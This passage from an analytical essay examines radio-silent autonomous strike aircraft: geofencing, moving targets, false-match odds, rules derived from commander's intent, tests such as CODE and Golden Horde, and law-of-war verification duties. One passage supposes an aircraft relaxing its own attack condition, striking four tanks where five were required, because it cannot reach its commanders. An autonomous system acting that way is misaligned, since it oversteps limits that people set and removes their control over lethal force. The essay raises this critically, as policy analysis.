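These results support keeping the fence separate from the software that issues commands, but they provide little evidence about whether a fence would work on a silent strike aircraft. The server ran on the ground and reached the drone by radio, whereas a silent aircraft would have to carry the checks on board. The fence limited only flight, in two dimensions, and the researchers assumed that the position data were correct. Refusing a point 50 km away 62 times is also an easy test, and it does not show what would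 happen 200 m inside a boundary with a position error of 4.6 km. Most of the flights were simulated, and the real ones took place in netted cages. Even a perfect fence would not stop the aircraft from attacking the wrong vehicle inside it.

### When the target can move

A fence around the target's last known position may no longer contain the target when the aircraft arrives. For example, a vehicle travelling at 30 km an hour could drive 135 km between the 22:00 image and 02:30. A circle with that radius covers about 57,000 square km, roughly the size of Croatia. The circle's area grows with the square of the time since the image. It is about 6,400 square km at take-off, ninety minutes after the image, and grows by almost 9,000 square km during the twenty-minute attack window.

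These figures are upper limits, because vehicles mostly keep to roads and a crew that is hiding may not move all night. But a vehicle at the centre of the 5 km attack area could leave it in ten minutes. Planners can keep the fence small and accept that the aircraft will often find nothing, or enlarge it and include more vehicles unrelated to the target.

The US Navy had this problem with the anti-ship version of the Tomahawk, which entered service in 1982. A ship fired the missile towards where the crew expected the target to be. According to *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, a technical history, it then flew a winding search pattern, scanning for enemy radar signals and using its own radar to lock on to a ship. It had a range of 460 km and flew at 880 km an hour, so the longest flights took about half an hour. In that time, a warship moving at 30 knots could travel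 29 km, so it could be anywhere in a circle of more than 2,600 square km.

Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* describes what this meant for crews, drawing on the memories of Bryan McGrath, a retired naval officer who trained on the missile in the 1980s and called it "a weapon we just didn't want to fire". The missile could fly farther than its ship could detect targets, so a helicopter or patrol aircraft had to find the target first. Unless that aircraft kept watching, the area where the target might be grew throughout the missile's flight. The missile could search a wide area, but a wider search made it more likely to encounter a merchant ship, which it could not reliably tell from a warship.

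According to CSIS, the Navy removed the missiles from its warships in 1994 and later converted them to another version. Scharre offers McGrath's account only as a possible explanation, but the U.S. Naval Institute gives a similar one. It says the fleet could not yet identify and target ships several hundred miles away, and a fast ship could move a long way before a subsonic missile arrived. The end of the Cold War probably mattered too, since McGrath thought the risk to merchant ships might have been acceptable in an all-out war with the Soviet Navy.

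McGrath most wanted a future missile to have a data link, so that people could update the target's position during the flight. The Navy's new anti-ship Tomahawk has a two-way link and a seeker that guides it to its target within a defined area of uncertainty, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy's USS Spruance destroyer fires new Maritime Strike Tomahawk missile* (2026). The surface fleet had an early version ready for use between July and September 2025. A radio-silent aircraft could use such a link only to receive a new target position.

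Uncrewed aircraft have an advantage over the old missile because, as Scharre points out, they can return with their weapons if they find no target. McGrath was reluctant to fire the missile without good evidence of a target because it would be lost whether it found one or not. An empty search by a drone wastes little more than a flight, so planners can accept a small fence and a short window. The same advantage could also tempt them to send the aircraft over a large area on thin evidence. Scharre expects drones to make such wide searches practical.

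### More area, more false matches

A larger attack area contains more objects that the software may mistake for a target. Suppose that 12 vehicles inside the 5 km fence look like the target, and that the software has a 2% chance of wrongly accepting each one. The chance that it rejects all 12 is 0.98^12, or about 78%, so the chance of at least one false match is about 22%.

If the planners double the radius, the area becomes four times as large. With lookalikes spread just as densely, it would contain about 48 of them, and the chance of at least one false match would rise to 62%, even though the software's error rate for each lookalike stays the same.

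The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake about one vehicle does not make a mistake about the next more likely. This may not hold if all 12 lookalikes are the same model of lorry, or if mist blurs the camera's view of all of them, because the software may then get them all wrong together. In the most extreme case, there is a 2% chance that it accepts all 12 and a 98% chance that it accepts none. The chance of at least one false match is then only 2%, but a mission with any false matches has 12. The average is about one false match for every four missions, whether the errors are independent or fully linked.

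The cap on attacks helps most when errors cluster. If errors are independent, a mission rarely produces more than two false matches, so a cap of two seldom makes a difference. On the bad night with 12 false matches, it would prevent at least ten wrong attacks.

A longer time window also increases the risk of a false match if the software examines the same vehicles repeatedly. Suppose the 2% applies to each look, and the aircraft looks at each of the 12 vehicles five times in twenty minutes. If all 60 looks were independent, the chance of at least one false match would be about 70%. Repeated looks at the same vehicle are probably not independent, so the figure would be lower, but still higher than for one look at each vehicle.

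Engineers measure the false-match rate in tests, and it may be much higher in the valley if the vehicles or weather there differ from those in the tests. At 10%, the original 12 lookalikes would give a 72% chance of at least one false match. Judging the plan therefore requires knowing how many lookalikes the planners expect in the attack area, who counted them and when, and whether the tests included vehicles like those in the valley.

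### When time or area runs out

The Department of Defense directive requires a weapon that cannot finish within the intended time and area to "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input". A radio-silent aircraft cannot ask for that input, so its only option is to terminate the engagement. If it can receive messages, the staff could send it an extension, but they would not know whether it needed more time or what it had found.

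The plan also has to specify what terminating involves. Boulanin and colleagues list stopping, self-destruction and return to a specific area as possible responses when a weapon operates outside its limits. An aircraft in flight cannot simply stop. If it returns, it may have to carry live weapons over the same towns again, and if it destroys itself, debris falls on whatever is below. The best choice may vary along the route, and planners have to make it before take-off.

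This provision is meant to keep the weapon within the time and area the commander intended, but the directive sets no maximum for either. A commander who intended a six-hour search of 10,000 square km could comply as easily as one who allowed twenty minutes in a single valley.

### Judging the limits together

Cook (2019), in *Taming Killer Robots*, proposes a way to judge that. Cook, a US Air Force lawyer, wanted to give "meaningful human control" a practical definition, and suggested that reviewers assess three factors:

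- **Time:** how long the weapon might operate between the moment people lose direct control and its last possible attack.
- **Geography:** how large an area it may attack in, and what kind of area it is. Open sea or uninhabited desert scores better than a few city blocks.
- **Discernment:** how carefully the weapon is likely to distinguish among targets and circumstances before it attacks.

Reviewers would weigh the factors together, so a weapon that did badly on one or two of them would have to do well on the rest. Cook applies the test to an anti-personnel land mine, the AMRAAM air-to-air missile and a planned US vessel for hunting submarines. The last row of the table adds version C of the invented mission, in which the aircraft cannot receive a recall order.

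| Weapon | Time | Geography | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel land mine | Practically unlimited | A few feet for each mine, but often large minefields | Very low |
| AMRAAM | Several minutes | Within about 100 km of launch, high in the air | High |
| Submarine-hunting vessel | Up to 90 days | Possibly huge stretches of ocean | Unknown when Cook wrote |
| Version C | 2 h 50 min | A valley with a hospital, 5 km radius | Depends on the target profile |

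Cook concludes that land mines would usually fail and that the missile would do much better. The vessel falls in between. He suggests improving it through regular contact with an operator, a smaller patrol area or narrower target criteria. Radio silence rules out regular contact, so only the other two remedies are available for version C.

The false-match calculation supports the idea that a good score on one factor can offset a bad one on another. Halving the radius of the attack area reduces the risk about as much as cutting the software's false-match rate to a quarter. But time and geography are linked when the target can move, because an extra hour of flight enlarges the area where the target might be. Planners who compensate for a longer flight with a smaller attack area therefore also make the aircraft less likely to find the target.

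Cook admits that the test leaves a large grey area that states would probably exploit, and that people could argue endlessly about how to weigh the factors. He replies that the law of war already relies on such judgements, for example when weighing military advantage against civilian harm, and that lawyers are used to making them. This is a fair defence of the test as a guide for reviewers, but it would be much less convincing if a state claimed that its weapon had passed and kept the reasoning secret.

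The discernment factor suits version A, the attack on a fixed building, poorly. Cook gives weapons that strike set coordinates a middling score, lower than that of a drone that looks for one particular target and checks the likely civilian harm before it attacks. But in version A, people have already chosen the building, so the weapon needs less discernment of its own. A middling score could make the mission look less controlled than it is.

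Cook's measure of time has a bigger problem, because he counts people as in control for as long as they can abort or divert the attack. If the aircraft in the invented mission can receive a recall order, he would not start to count time at midnight, even though nobody can see what the aircraft is doing. The measure also leaves out the age of the information behind the decision, so an aircraft using a week-old photograph would get the same score for time as one using a photograph taken just before midnight.

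## Turning commander's intent into rules for the unexpected

Limits on target, place and time restrict an attack, but they do not specify what the aircraft should do if the scene within those limits has changed. The tanks may have left, or a bus may have parked beside them. Armies have long prepared people for such surprises by telling them why a mission matters as well as what to do.

### What intent does among people

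Suppose a captain orders a lieutenant to hold a hill because it protects a bridge, and the enemy then goes around the hill. A lieutenant who knows only the order stays put and loses the bridge, but one who knows the reason can leave the hill and defend the bridge without having to ask.

The captain's reason is the core of the commander's intent. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) uses the definition in Australian doctrine, a "clear and concise expression of the operation's purpose, method and end state". The same doctrine requires subordinates to depart from a plan that no longer serves the purpose, as long as they stay within the commander's bounds, and calls this disciplined initiative. Most Western armies say they command this way, and the practice goes back to the Prussian army.

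A written statement of the commander's intent is not enough. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them US Army researchers, describe two meetings that armies hold before a mission. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission and the intent so that the commander can correct misunderstandings before anyone moves. In a back briefing, they explain in detail how they plan to carry out their tasks and what could go wrong. Madison and colleagues partly blame reliance on radio instead of face-to-face briefings for the confusion at Nasiriyah in Iraq in 2003, when an American A-10 attacked a unit of US Marines.

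The lieutenant also knows a great deal that isn't in the order. If refugees are crowding the bridge, the lieutenant can take them into account without a written rule about refugees.

### What the software receives instead

To give the aircraft instructions that a reviewer can check, the staff have to translate the commander's purpose into things the aircraft's sensors and clock can measure. They can set priorities among targets, conditions that must hold before an attack, prohibitions that rule an attack out, and a default action for every case the other instructions do not cover.

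In version B of the invented mission, a friendly brigade will cross a river at 05:00, and the commander wants to keep the six tanks away from the crossing until the brigade is across. The instructions might look like this.

| Instruction | Setting for version B |
|---|---|
| Priorities | The six tanks first, then a fuel store 8 km away that supplies them |
| Condition for attacking the tanks | At least five tanks within 300 m of one another, and within 1 km of where the 22:00 image showed them |
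| Prohibition | No attack while any vehicle other than a tank is within 200 m of the target |
| Default action | Return without firing |

The river crossing does not appear in the table. The staff used the purpose to write the rules, and the aircraft carries only the rules.

The second target needs as much preparation as the first. Someone has to decide that the fuel store is a lawful target, estimate who might be near it at night, and give it its own attack area. If the staff add it at 22:55 just to fill an empty box on the form, the aircraft may attack the target that people examined least.

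The wording of the prohibition also matters. If fog blinds the camera, the software detects no other vehicles within 200 m, so the prohibition, read literally, does not apply. To prevent an attack in that case, the staff can instead allow the aircraft to attack only if the camera has had a clear view of the whole 200 m circle within the last minute and has detected nothing there but tanks.

### What to do about each surprise

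For each surprise, the planners can let the aircraft strike anyway, send it to the second target or bring it home.

| At 02:30 | For striking the tanks | For trying the fuel store | For returning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target absent | Very little, since bombing the old position achieves nothing | People chose it, and it cannot drive away | Whatever made the tanks leave may have changed things at the fuel store too |
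| Target moved | They may still be the selected group if they moved together | It avoids guessing which tanks these are | Another unit's tanks, perhaps friendly ones, may have taken their place |
| Unexpected people or vehicles | The people may be the tank crews | Nobody may be near it | The commander accepted the risks of a different scene |
| Sensor degraded | Very little, since the software may not recognise the tanks | The aircraft can find it by position alone | The aircraft cannot check for bystanders at either place |
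| Position uncertain | The camera can still recognise tanks | Very little, if the aircraft finds it by position | The aircraft may be outside its geofence |
| Another aircraft lost | The brigade may now depend on this one | It may have been the lost aircraft's target | The defences may be stronger than the planners expected |

A plan that has a single rule, "technical fault: go to second target," is dangerous because it treats a bad camera and a bad position estimate the same way. If the camera is bad, the second target, a fuel store, is at least still where the map shows it. But going there is the worst choice available when the position estimate is bad, because an aircraft that is 4 km off course would bomb whatever lies 4 km from the fuel store.

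A rule about people near the tanks is harder to write. Crews often sleep beside their vehicles, so a rule against attacking with anyone nearby would cancel most attacks on crewed tanks. But at night a thermal camera shows people as warm figures, without enough detail to distinguish a gunner from a farmer. Waiting sometimes helps. If a lorry is driving past, the aircraft can circle for five minutes and look again, but this burns fuel, uses up part of its twenty-minute window and exposes it to air defences for longer.

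A silent aircraft may not be able to tell when another one is lost. If the planners let it assume a loss whenever it fails to detect its partner, both aircraft may attack the same target. If they program every aircraft to return after one loss, an opponent can end the mission by shooting down a single aircraft.

A simple calculation makes the choice between striking and returning more explicit. Let B be the gain from hitting the right target and H the harm from hitting a wrong one, both compared with returning, and let p be the probability that the target is right. Striking is better on average only if pB > (1 − p)H, which means p must exceed H/(H + B). If the staff consider a wrong strike nine times as bad as a right one is good, p must exceed 90%, and if they consider it three times as bad, p must exceed 75%.

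Any threshold for attacking implies a ratio of harm to gain, and it is better for the commander to choose that ratio than for an engineer to set it by accident. The formula does not decide whether an attack is lawful, because the law forbids some attacks however large the gain. A software confidence score of 90% also may not mean the software is right 90% of the time.

Several surprises can also occur at once. Each of the six may be present or absent, which gives 64 combinations, and no staff will write a rule for each in the hour between the image and the authorization. The default action covers any combination without a rule. For a silent aircraft, the Department of Defense rule on unfinished attacks already means that this default must be to stop the attack. Similarly, *Navigating the Minefield* (Bell, 2025), a paper for the US Army War College, would permit only limited autonomous responses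 when communications fail, under strict conditions programmed in advance.

Returning also puts the brigade at risk. If the aircraft flies home by the same route and keeps silent for as long as it did on the way out, it cannot report before 05:00. The brigade would start across the river without knowing whether anyone had stopped the tanks. A commander who chooses this default therefore has to arrange other protection for the crossing before hearing from the aircraft.

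### The same rules with opposite results

At 02:30 the aircraft arrives and finds no tanks along the trees. The condition for the first target fails, so the aircraft flies on to the fuel store. Its camera has a clear view and detects no vehicles nearby. At 02:41 it bombs the store.

Suppose first that the tanks had driven to a wood near the river at midnight and were waiting there for fuel, without which they could not reach the crossing by 05:00. The aircraft never found the tanks, but it achieved what the commander wanted, and the staff had chosen the second target well.

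Now suppose the brigade found a weak spot and crossed early, at 00:30. The tanks withdrew. By 02:00 the brigade's leading troops had captured the fuel store, parked their vehicles under its sheds and gone inside to rest. The brigade was counting on the fuel for the next day's advance. The aircraft's sensors detect exactly what they detected before. The aircraft follows every rule and attacks, killing friendly soldiers and burning the fuel, even though the crossing it was sent to protect is already over.

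The aircraft's only clue was that the tanks had gone. In the first case this meant that the threat had moved closer, and in the second that it was over, but the staff's rule treated both alike. A pilot who knew the purpose of the strike would at least have had reason to wonder why the tanks had left. The staff could remove the fuel store from the plan, but then the aircraft would also go home in the first case and leave the tanks free to attack. Otherwise they would need to send a message cancelling the strike, which works only if the aircraft can receive it.

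### CODE and Golden Horde

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested rules of this kind in a programme called Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE), which ran until 2019. Before CODE, a drone that lost contact with its operators went back to its last programmed mission. CODE's software was meant to let a group of drones adapt together instead.

DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of tests in Arizona. A human mission commander gave objectives to up to six real and 24 simulated aircraft. The testers then cut off communications and satellite navigation for long periods while the aircraft searched for targets behind simulated air defences and carried out mock attacks. Some of the targets were not in the plan and appeared without warning. According to DARPA, the aircraft "retained mission plan intent"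 without live human direction.

In CODE's last demonstration, in February 2019, six small Tigershark drones flew four runs alongside up to 14 virtual aircraft (DARPA, 2019). The Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft CODE was meant for. The US Navy then took over the software.

These were serious tests of adapting without an operator, but the aircraft kept only objectives and ways of dividing them up, which is less than "intent" suggests. Neither announcement gives a rate of missed or wrongly chosen targets, or describes a case in which the objectives themselves had stopped making sense. The drones also shared information with one another, which an aircraft under complete radio silence cannot do.

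Golden Horde, a US Air Force programme, applied similar ideas to bombs. Its engineers fitted Small Diameter Bombs with radios, a seeker that homes in on satellite-navigation jammers, and a processor. Mission planners loaded rules of engagement in advance, along with an approved list of group behaviours, or "plays", that the bombs could switch on under certain conditions.

In the first test, on 15 December 2020, an F-16 released two of these bombs over a range in Florida. They detected a jammer and identified two targets that the preloaded rules ranked higher. The bombs hit neither of those two targets and fell on a preset failsafe location instead. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2021) reported that someone had loaded the wrong software, so the new target locations never reached the navigation system.

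This is good evidence for having a default action. The software that ranked the targets had worked, and a list of battlefield contingencies would not have included a faulty connection inside the bomb. The default worked anyway because it did not depend on knowing what had gone wrong. But a bomb cannot fly home, so its default has to be an explosion or an impact somewhere. That place is easy to choose on a test range, but in a war someone would have to choose it from an image that is hours old, and people might have moved in since it was taken.

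The second test, on 19 February 2021, went better. According to AFRL, four bombs detected a target that appeared during the flight, followed their rules, divided several targets among themselves and struck them in a coordinated attack. The last test, in May, added a link from outside the group. AFRL said a ground station sent six networked bombs a new high-priority target in flight. The laboratory cancelled planned flights with decoys and moved the work largely into simulation. It had already said that it did not intend to put the technology into this bomb.

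AFRL called the weapons semi-autonomous because they obeyed preset rules and used only approved plays. That is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's definition, which requires an operator to select the targets, because no operator can have selected a target that nobody knew about at take-off.

### Uncrewed combat aircraft in 2025 and 2026

More recent tests have used bigger aircraft and kept people more closely involved. Several air forces are developing uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed fighters. In December 2025 an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat hit a target drone with an air-to-air missile, and in July 2026 the US Air Force announced the first live shot from one of its own uncrewed jets, the YFQ-44A, according to Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026). The target in the US test existed only as data. The maker, Anduril, said its software received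 the target's track, an operator told the aircraft to attack, and the aircraft fired "as instructed".

In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, a general says that such tests show the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The general also says that a human operator makes every decision to release a weapon and keeps command of the aircraft "at all times". The autonomy therefore begins after a person has decided to fire, although "pilot-defined parameters" sounds like a preset engagement envelope.

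Later tests have followed the same pattern. *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) reports that an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in flight in October. The other American design, the YFQ-42A, fired its first missile at the end of November. According to *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile And Did It From Its Weapons* (Rogoway, 2026), the Air Force said that earlier flights had checked the data link and whether the aircraft executed operator commands precisely.

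These tests show that uncrewed jets can carry and fire missiles on command, but they provide almost no evidence about version B. An operator in contact with the aircraft can deal with a missing target or an unexpected bus, so the tests did not depend on how well anyone had written the rules for those cases.

### Can people command a machine by intent?

Hepworth and colleagues think that militaries should go further and treat machines more like subordinates. In their view, "meaningful human control" assumes constant supervision, which an opponent can interrupt by jamming the link. Armies already deal with lost communications by delegating, so they argue that a commander should be able to give a machine a purpose, some constraints and the authority to work out the rest. They call this "meaningful human command", a phrase they take from Devitt, who used it for a different proposal.

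In 2020, Bunker judged that commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative only partly applied to machines. Hepworth and colleagues, relying mainly on a fictional story, change all three ratings to "yes", though they limit initiative to a "functionally bounded" form. They leave mutual trust at "no".

In the story, a driverless vehicle takes a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to put concealment ahead of speed, and to send a recommendation if a detour adds more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message does not get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it. The paper presents this as the machine equivalent of good initiative.

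This behaviour is probably right for an ambulance, but it would be alarming in a strike aircraft. Suppose the aircraft finds four tanks where the condition requires five, cannot reach anyone, and concludes that four is close enough to serve the purpose. It would have loosened its own permission to kill because the radio was off, which is close to what the Pentagon's old lost-communications rule was meant to prevent. The commander in the story could still have ordered the vehicle to turn round, but nobody can approve or reverse a strike once the bomb has been released.

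The story also assumes that the vehicle understood what the commander wanted, which is the point in dispute. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that machines' understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined" in research on shared understanding, and they list two-way communication between commander and robot among the main requirements of their model. A silent aircraft can confirm its orders before midnight but cannot report back afterwards.

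The objection is strongest against a plain list of rules, which contains no purpose. Large language models complicate it, because they can take an order in ordinary words, restate it and reason about cases that nobody listed. A model on board might have noticed that the missing tanks were a bad sign. But a good restatement is weaker evidence of understanding from a model than from a lieutenant. The captain can infer a lot from a lieutenant's few correct sentences because they have trained together and share a sense of what no sane officer would do. Nobody yet knows how much to infer when a model produces the same sentences.

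Commanders could keep some of the benefit of initiative by letting the aircraft wait, change its route or go home when something seems wrong, but not relax a condition for attacking. In the fuel store example, this might have saved the friendly soldiers. It might also have sent the aircraft home when the tanks really were waiting for fuel, so the commander would still be accepting more missed targets in exchange for fewer strikes on the wrong ones.

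The staff can also hold a kind of back briefing before take-off by running the mission software through a few dozen invented versions of the situation at 02:30 and showing the commander what the aircraft would do in each. A commander who watched it bomb the fuel store after the tanks had gone might well ask what would happen if the brigade had got there first, but the rehearsal would catch that mistake only if someone thought to ask.

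## Checking the plan against the law of war

Even if the staff had foreseen the brigade's early crossing and corrected their rules, the strike could still have been unlawful. The law of war sets the same conditions for every attack, whether a pilot or a program releases the bomb. Three of these conditions matter most for a silent mission.

Distinction means that attackers may target only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. It also protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting.

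Even when a target is lawful, the rule of proportionality forbids a commander to launch an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule sets no numerical ratio between the two. It depends on what the commander could expect beforehand, so a strike on an isolated tank does not break it just because a shepherd nobody could have foreseen was sleeping nearby, while a strike beside an apartment block expected to be full may break it even if the residents were out. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, commanders must also count foreseeable indirect harm, such as harm to hospital patients if a bomb would cut the hospital's power.

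Precautions are the practical steps that make distinction and proportionality work. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol lists them.

### Article 57 and the states outside the treaty

The rule numbers in the table come from the Red Cross's study of customary law. Customary law binds states without a treaty because states generally follow it and accept it as obligatory.

| Duty | Customary rule | Effect of radio silence |
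|---|---|---|
| Do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective | 16 | Nobody can look through the aircraft's camera at 02:30 |
| Choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm | 17 | Silence is one of the tactics the commander is choosing |
| Assess whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive | 18 | The staff must estimate hours ahead who will be near the target |
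| Cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful | 19 | After midnight, people can do this only if the aircraft can receive an order |
| Warn civilians effectively, unless circumstances do not permit it | 20 | A warning could give away the attack that silence is meant to hide |
| Among targets offering a similar advantage, choose the one least dangerous to civilians | 21 | In version C, the aircraft makes this choice |

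The duty to cancel or suspend an attack applies if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Article 57 does not specify to whom this must become apparent. But under the duty to verify, commanders must do everything feasible to obtain this information, so they cannot argue that nothing became apparent because nobody was watching.

More than 170 states have joined the protocol. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey have not, so the duties bind them only as customary law. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes the duty to verify as customary. The US military's manual similarly requires attackers to review how accurate and reliable their information is and to confirm that the person or object is the intended target.

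According to the UN transcript, Turkey's delegate told the UN expert group on 4 September that the word "must" in the group's text reflects only obligations a state already has. Turkey did not accept that this wording was settled customary law for states outside the relevant treaties. Officers in a coalition may therefore agree on what to check but disagree about whether the law requires them to check it.

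### The four parts of verification

Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, asks when people must complete the duty to verify if a machine selects the target. He divides verification into four parts:

- **Gathering information** about the possible target and its surroundings.
- **Judging reliability**, which means deciding how far to trust that information.
- **Legal characterization**, which means deciding whether the target is a military objective that the law allows people to attack.
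- **Individuation**, which means confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that the other checks concern.

His argument depends on the claim that the duty applies to the particular object rather than to its class. Rocket launchers are military objectives by nature, but that does not establish whether the object in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry. Article 57 refers to "the objectives to be attacked", and a 1958 draft of the rule already required attackers to make sure these were "duly identified".

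Sari also draws on war-crimes cases from the former Yugoslavia. The judges who examined the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. An assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls was not enough. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded forces besieging Sarajevo, the appeal judges refused to treat attacks as lawful just because they fell in a certain kind of zone.

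The duty to verify a target continues until the attack. A headquarters may approve a target weeks in advance from a folder of intelligence, and the object may have changed by the time of the attack. The British manual requires staff to keep reviewing target lists as new information arrives. The Danish and Norwegian manuals state that putting a target on an approved list does not complete the duty. In NATO doctrine, positive identification just before the attack matches the actual object to the folder, and Sari treats verification as complete at that point.

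When a machine selects the target, the operator has no particular object to identify at activation. Sari concludes that people cannot complete verification at that point, and that the machine must pick out the individual target. He finds nothing in Article 57 that reserves this work for people, although "those who plan or decide upon an attack" remain responsible for it. He notes that the French text, unlike the English, is not limited to natural persons. This is thin support, because the diplomats who drafted the text in the 1970s are unlikely to have considered software when choosing pronouns. His better argument is that the rule makes people responsible without specifying which instruments they may use.

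Sari does not require certainty. The duty to check a target is a duty of effort, so a commander who checked properly and was wrong has not necessarily broken it. States disagree about how much doubt should stop an attack. Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, France and Spain require "reasonable certainty", and the United States requires an honest belief held in good faith. Sari prefers a standard that varies with the military advantage and the harm a mistake would cause, which is close to the H/(H + B) calculation for deciding whether to strike or return.

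### Harpy and SPICE-250

Sari applies the four parts to two simplified weapons, one modelled on the Harpy and the other on the SPICE-250. He gives the second a harder task than aircrew normally give the real bomb. The simplified version searches an area for several classes of target, such as mobile air defences and self-propelled guns, without being given their locations.

| Part of verification | Weapon modelled on Harpy | Weapon modelled on SPICE-250 |
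|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People compile the library of radar signals, and the weapon detects signals in its area | People prepare the target profiles, and the weapon searches for objects |
| Judging reliability | People set the required confidence, and the weapon compares each signal with the library | People set the required confidence, and the weapon compares each object with features it has learned |
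| Legal characterization | People complete it before launch | People complete it before launch, unless the weapon can adjust its own profiles |
| Individuation | The weapon identifies a particular radar and attacks at once | The weapon identifies an object, ranks it against others and tracks it until impact |

Both weapons take part in three of the four parts, but Sari considers the Harpy's share modest. The Harpy detects the signal that defines the class, so a match applies the human legal decision fairly directly. The other weapon relies on learned features that only stand in for the legally relevant ones. If it could also change its own profiles or confidence threshold, it might begin to change the legal category that people had approved.

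This comparison is persuasive on whether an object is a hostile radar. It is less helpful on proportionality, because a radar signal doesn't show whether civilians are nearby. A camera might be better for detecting them.

A weapon's name is also a poor guide to how people and software share the work. Aircrew using the SPICE-250 normally assign each bomb a particular target. The bomb's maker has said that the user's policy and rules of engagement determine whether a bomb that cannot find its target may attack something else. A reviewer therefore needs the settings for the particular mission as well as the weapon's manual.

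### The Red Cross position

The ICRC draws nearly the opposite conclusion about timing. It accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks but insists that people must determine whether an attack is lawful. An autonomous weapon acts alone after activation, so people can make that decision only beforehand. Before activating the weapon, commanders must ensure that every strike it might make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. They must also allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes before the strike.

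But the same paper states that instructions issued in advance "will not, on their own, constitute sufficient precautions", because the duty to cancel or suspend an attack continues. Placing all the legal assessments before activation is compatible with this duty if people make a complete assessment beforehand and can still stop the weapon when new facts undermine that assessment.

The Red Cross wants autonomous weapons to let users monitor the situation and intervene in time, a standard that a silent aircraft cannot fully meet. It does not rule out weapons that lack this ability, but it would require them to destroy or neutralize themselves, with a backup that deactivates them. It adds that such features do not by themselves satisfy the duty to take all feasible precautions. Under this approach, a mission file that expires at 02:50 is necessary, but planners must still take all other feasible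 precautions.

Sari argues that the Red Cross should drop its claim that people can never delegate legal assessments to a machine, because the claim would prohibit more than the Red Cross intends. If only people may make these assessments, and nobody can assess a particular target before the machine finds it, then no autonomous weapon could ever comply with the law, which neither the Red Cross nor most states believe.

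The Red Cross could answer that people can verify a whole area at once. If the staff know that everything in a stretch of desert that could match the target profile is an enemy tank, they know that any match the weapon might find there is one too. The Sarajevo ruling counts against reasoning from zones, but civilians lived throughout that city, so the ruling does not clearly settle the case of an empty desert. The harder problem is that what the staff know about the area may no longer be true when the weapon arrives.

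For example, suppose that in version C the 12 lookalikes in the valley are civilian lorries, each with a 2% chance of a false match, and that the valley also contains two real air-defence vehicles, each of which the software recognises 90% of the time. On average, a search produces 1.8 correct matches and 0.24 false ones, so about 88% of matches are correct. If both air-defence vehicles leave at 01:00, any match after that is false, even though the software works as well as before.

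How certain people can be about the object the aircraft attacks therefore depends on both the confidence threshold they set before launch and what is in the valley, which the staff have to estimate. Sari is right that the final identification can happen only when the aircraft finds something. But people who delegate that step still have to assess the area, as the Red Cross demands, because otherwise nobody can tell how likely a match is to be correct.

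### How long an advance assessment lasts

Vincent Boulanin, Laura Bruun and Netta Goussac left three questions open in a 2021 report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Sari summarizes them as how far ahead people may make the legal assessments, how long an assessment remains valid after activation, and whether someone has to keep it current.

Sari would answer yes to the last question because he considers verification a continuing duty. The ICRC wants people to collect and analyse information until the attack is launched and, as far as feasible, during it. Neither gives a number of hours for the other two questions. A single number would make little sense, since an assessment that depends on an empty road may be out of date within minutes, while one that depends on a bunker's position may remain valid for months. A plan should therefore identify the facts its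 legal conclusion depends on and explain why the staff expect each one to remain true until 02:50.

The answer also depends on when the attack begins. The Red Cross says it begins at activation, after which the weapon needs no further human intervention to select and engage targets. The SIPRI report discusses this starting point and two later ones, when the system identifies a possible target and when it selects one for the use of force.

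Planners have some control over when activation happens. If the aircraft needs nothing more from people after take-off, activation in the Red Cross's sense is at 23:30 at the latest. If the software cannot attack without a final confirmation over the radio link at midnight, activation is at midnight, and the commander can use anything the staff have learned in the meantime. That confirmation is useful only if someone has looked at the target again, because otherwise the commander is still relying on information from 22:00.

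### What is feasible when the attacker chooses silence

"Feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. These include the risk to friendly forces and competing demands for reconnaissance. A commander could argue that asking a person to check the target at 02:30 was not feasible because a transmission would have exposed the aircraft.

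That may be true at 02:30, but the commander chose a silent mission several hours earlier. According to the ICRC, using an autonomous weapon cannot by itself justify skipping a precaution that would otherwise have been feasible, including one that another weapon or method would have allowed. If a different weapon would let a person intervene and so reduce civilian harm, the law may require the commander to choose it.

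Sari is more permissive. He agrees that, other things being equal, people must take part if they can feasibly verify the target with more confidence than the machine. But he would accept full delegation if involving people would delay the attack so much that it lost almost all its military advantage, provided that the machine met the required standard of certainty and the military benefit outweighed the likely humanitarian harm. His argument is about delay, but it probably extends to radio silence, because exposure could destroy the advantage just as completely.

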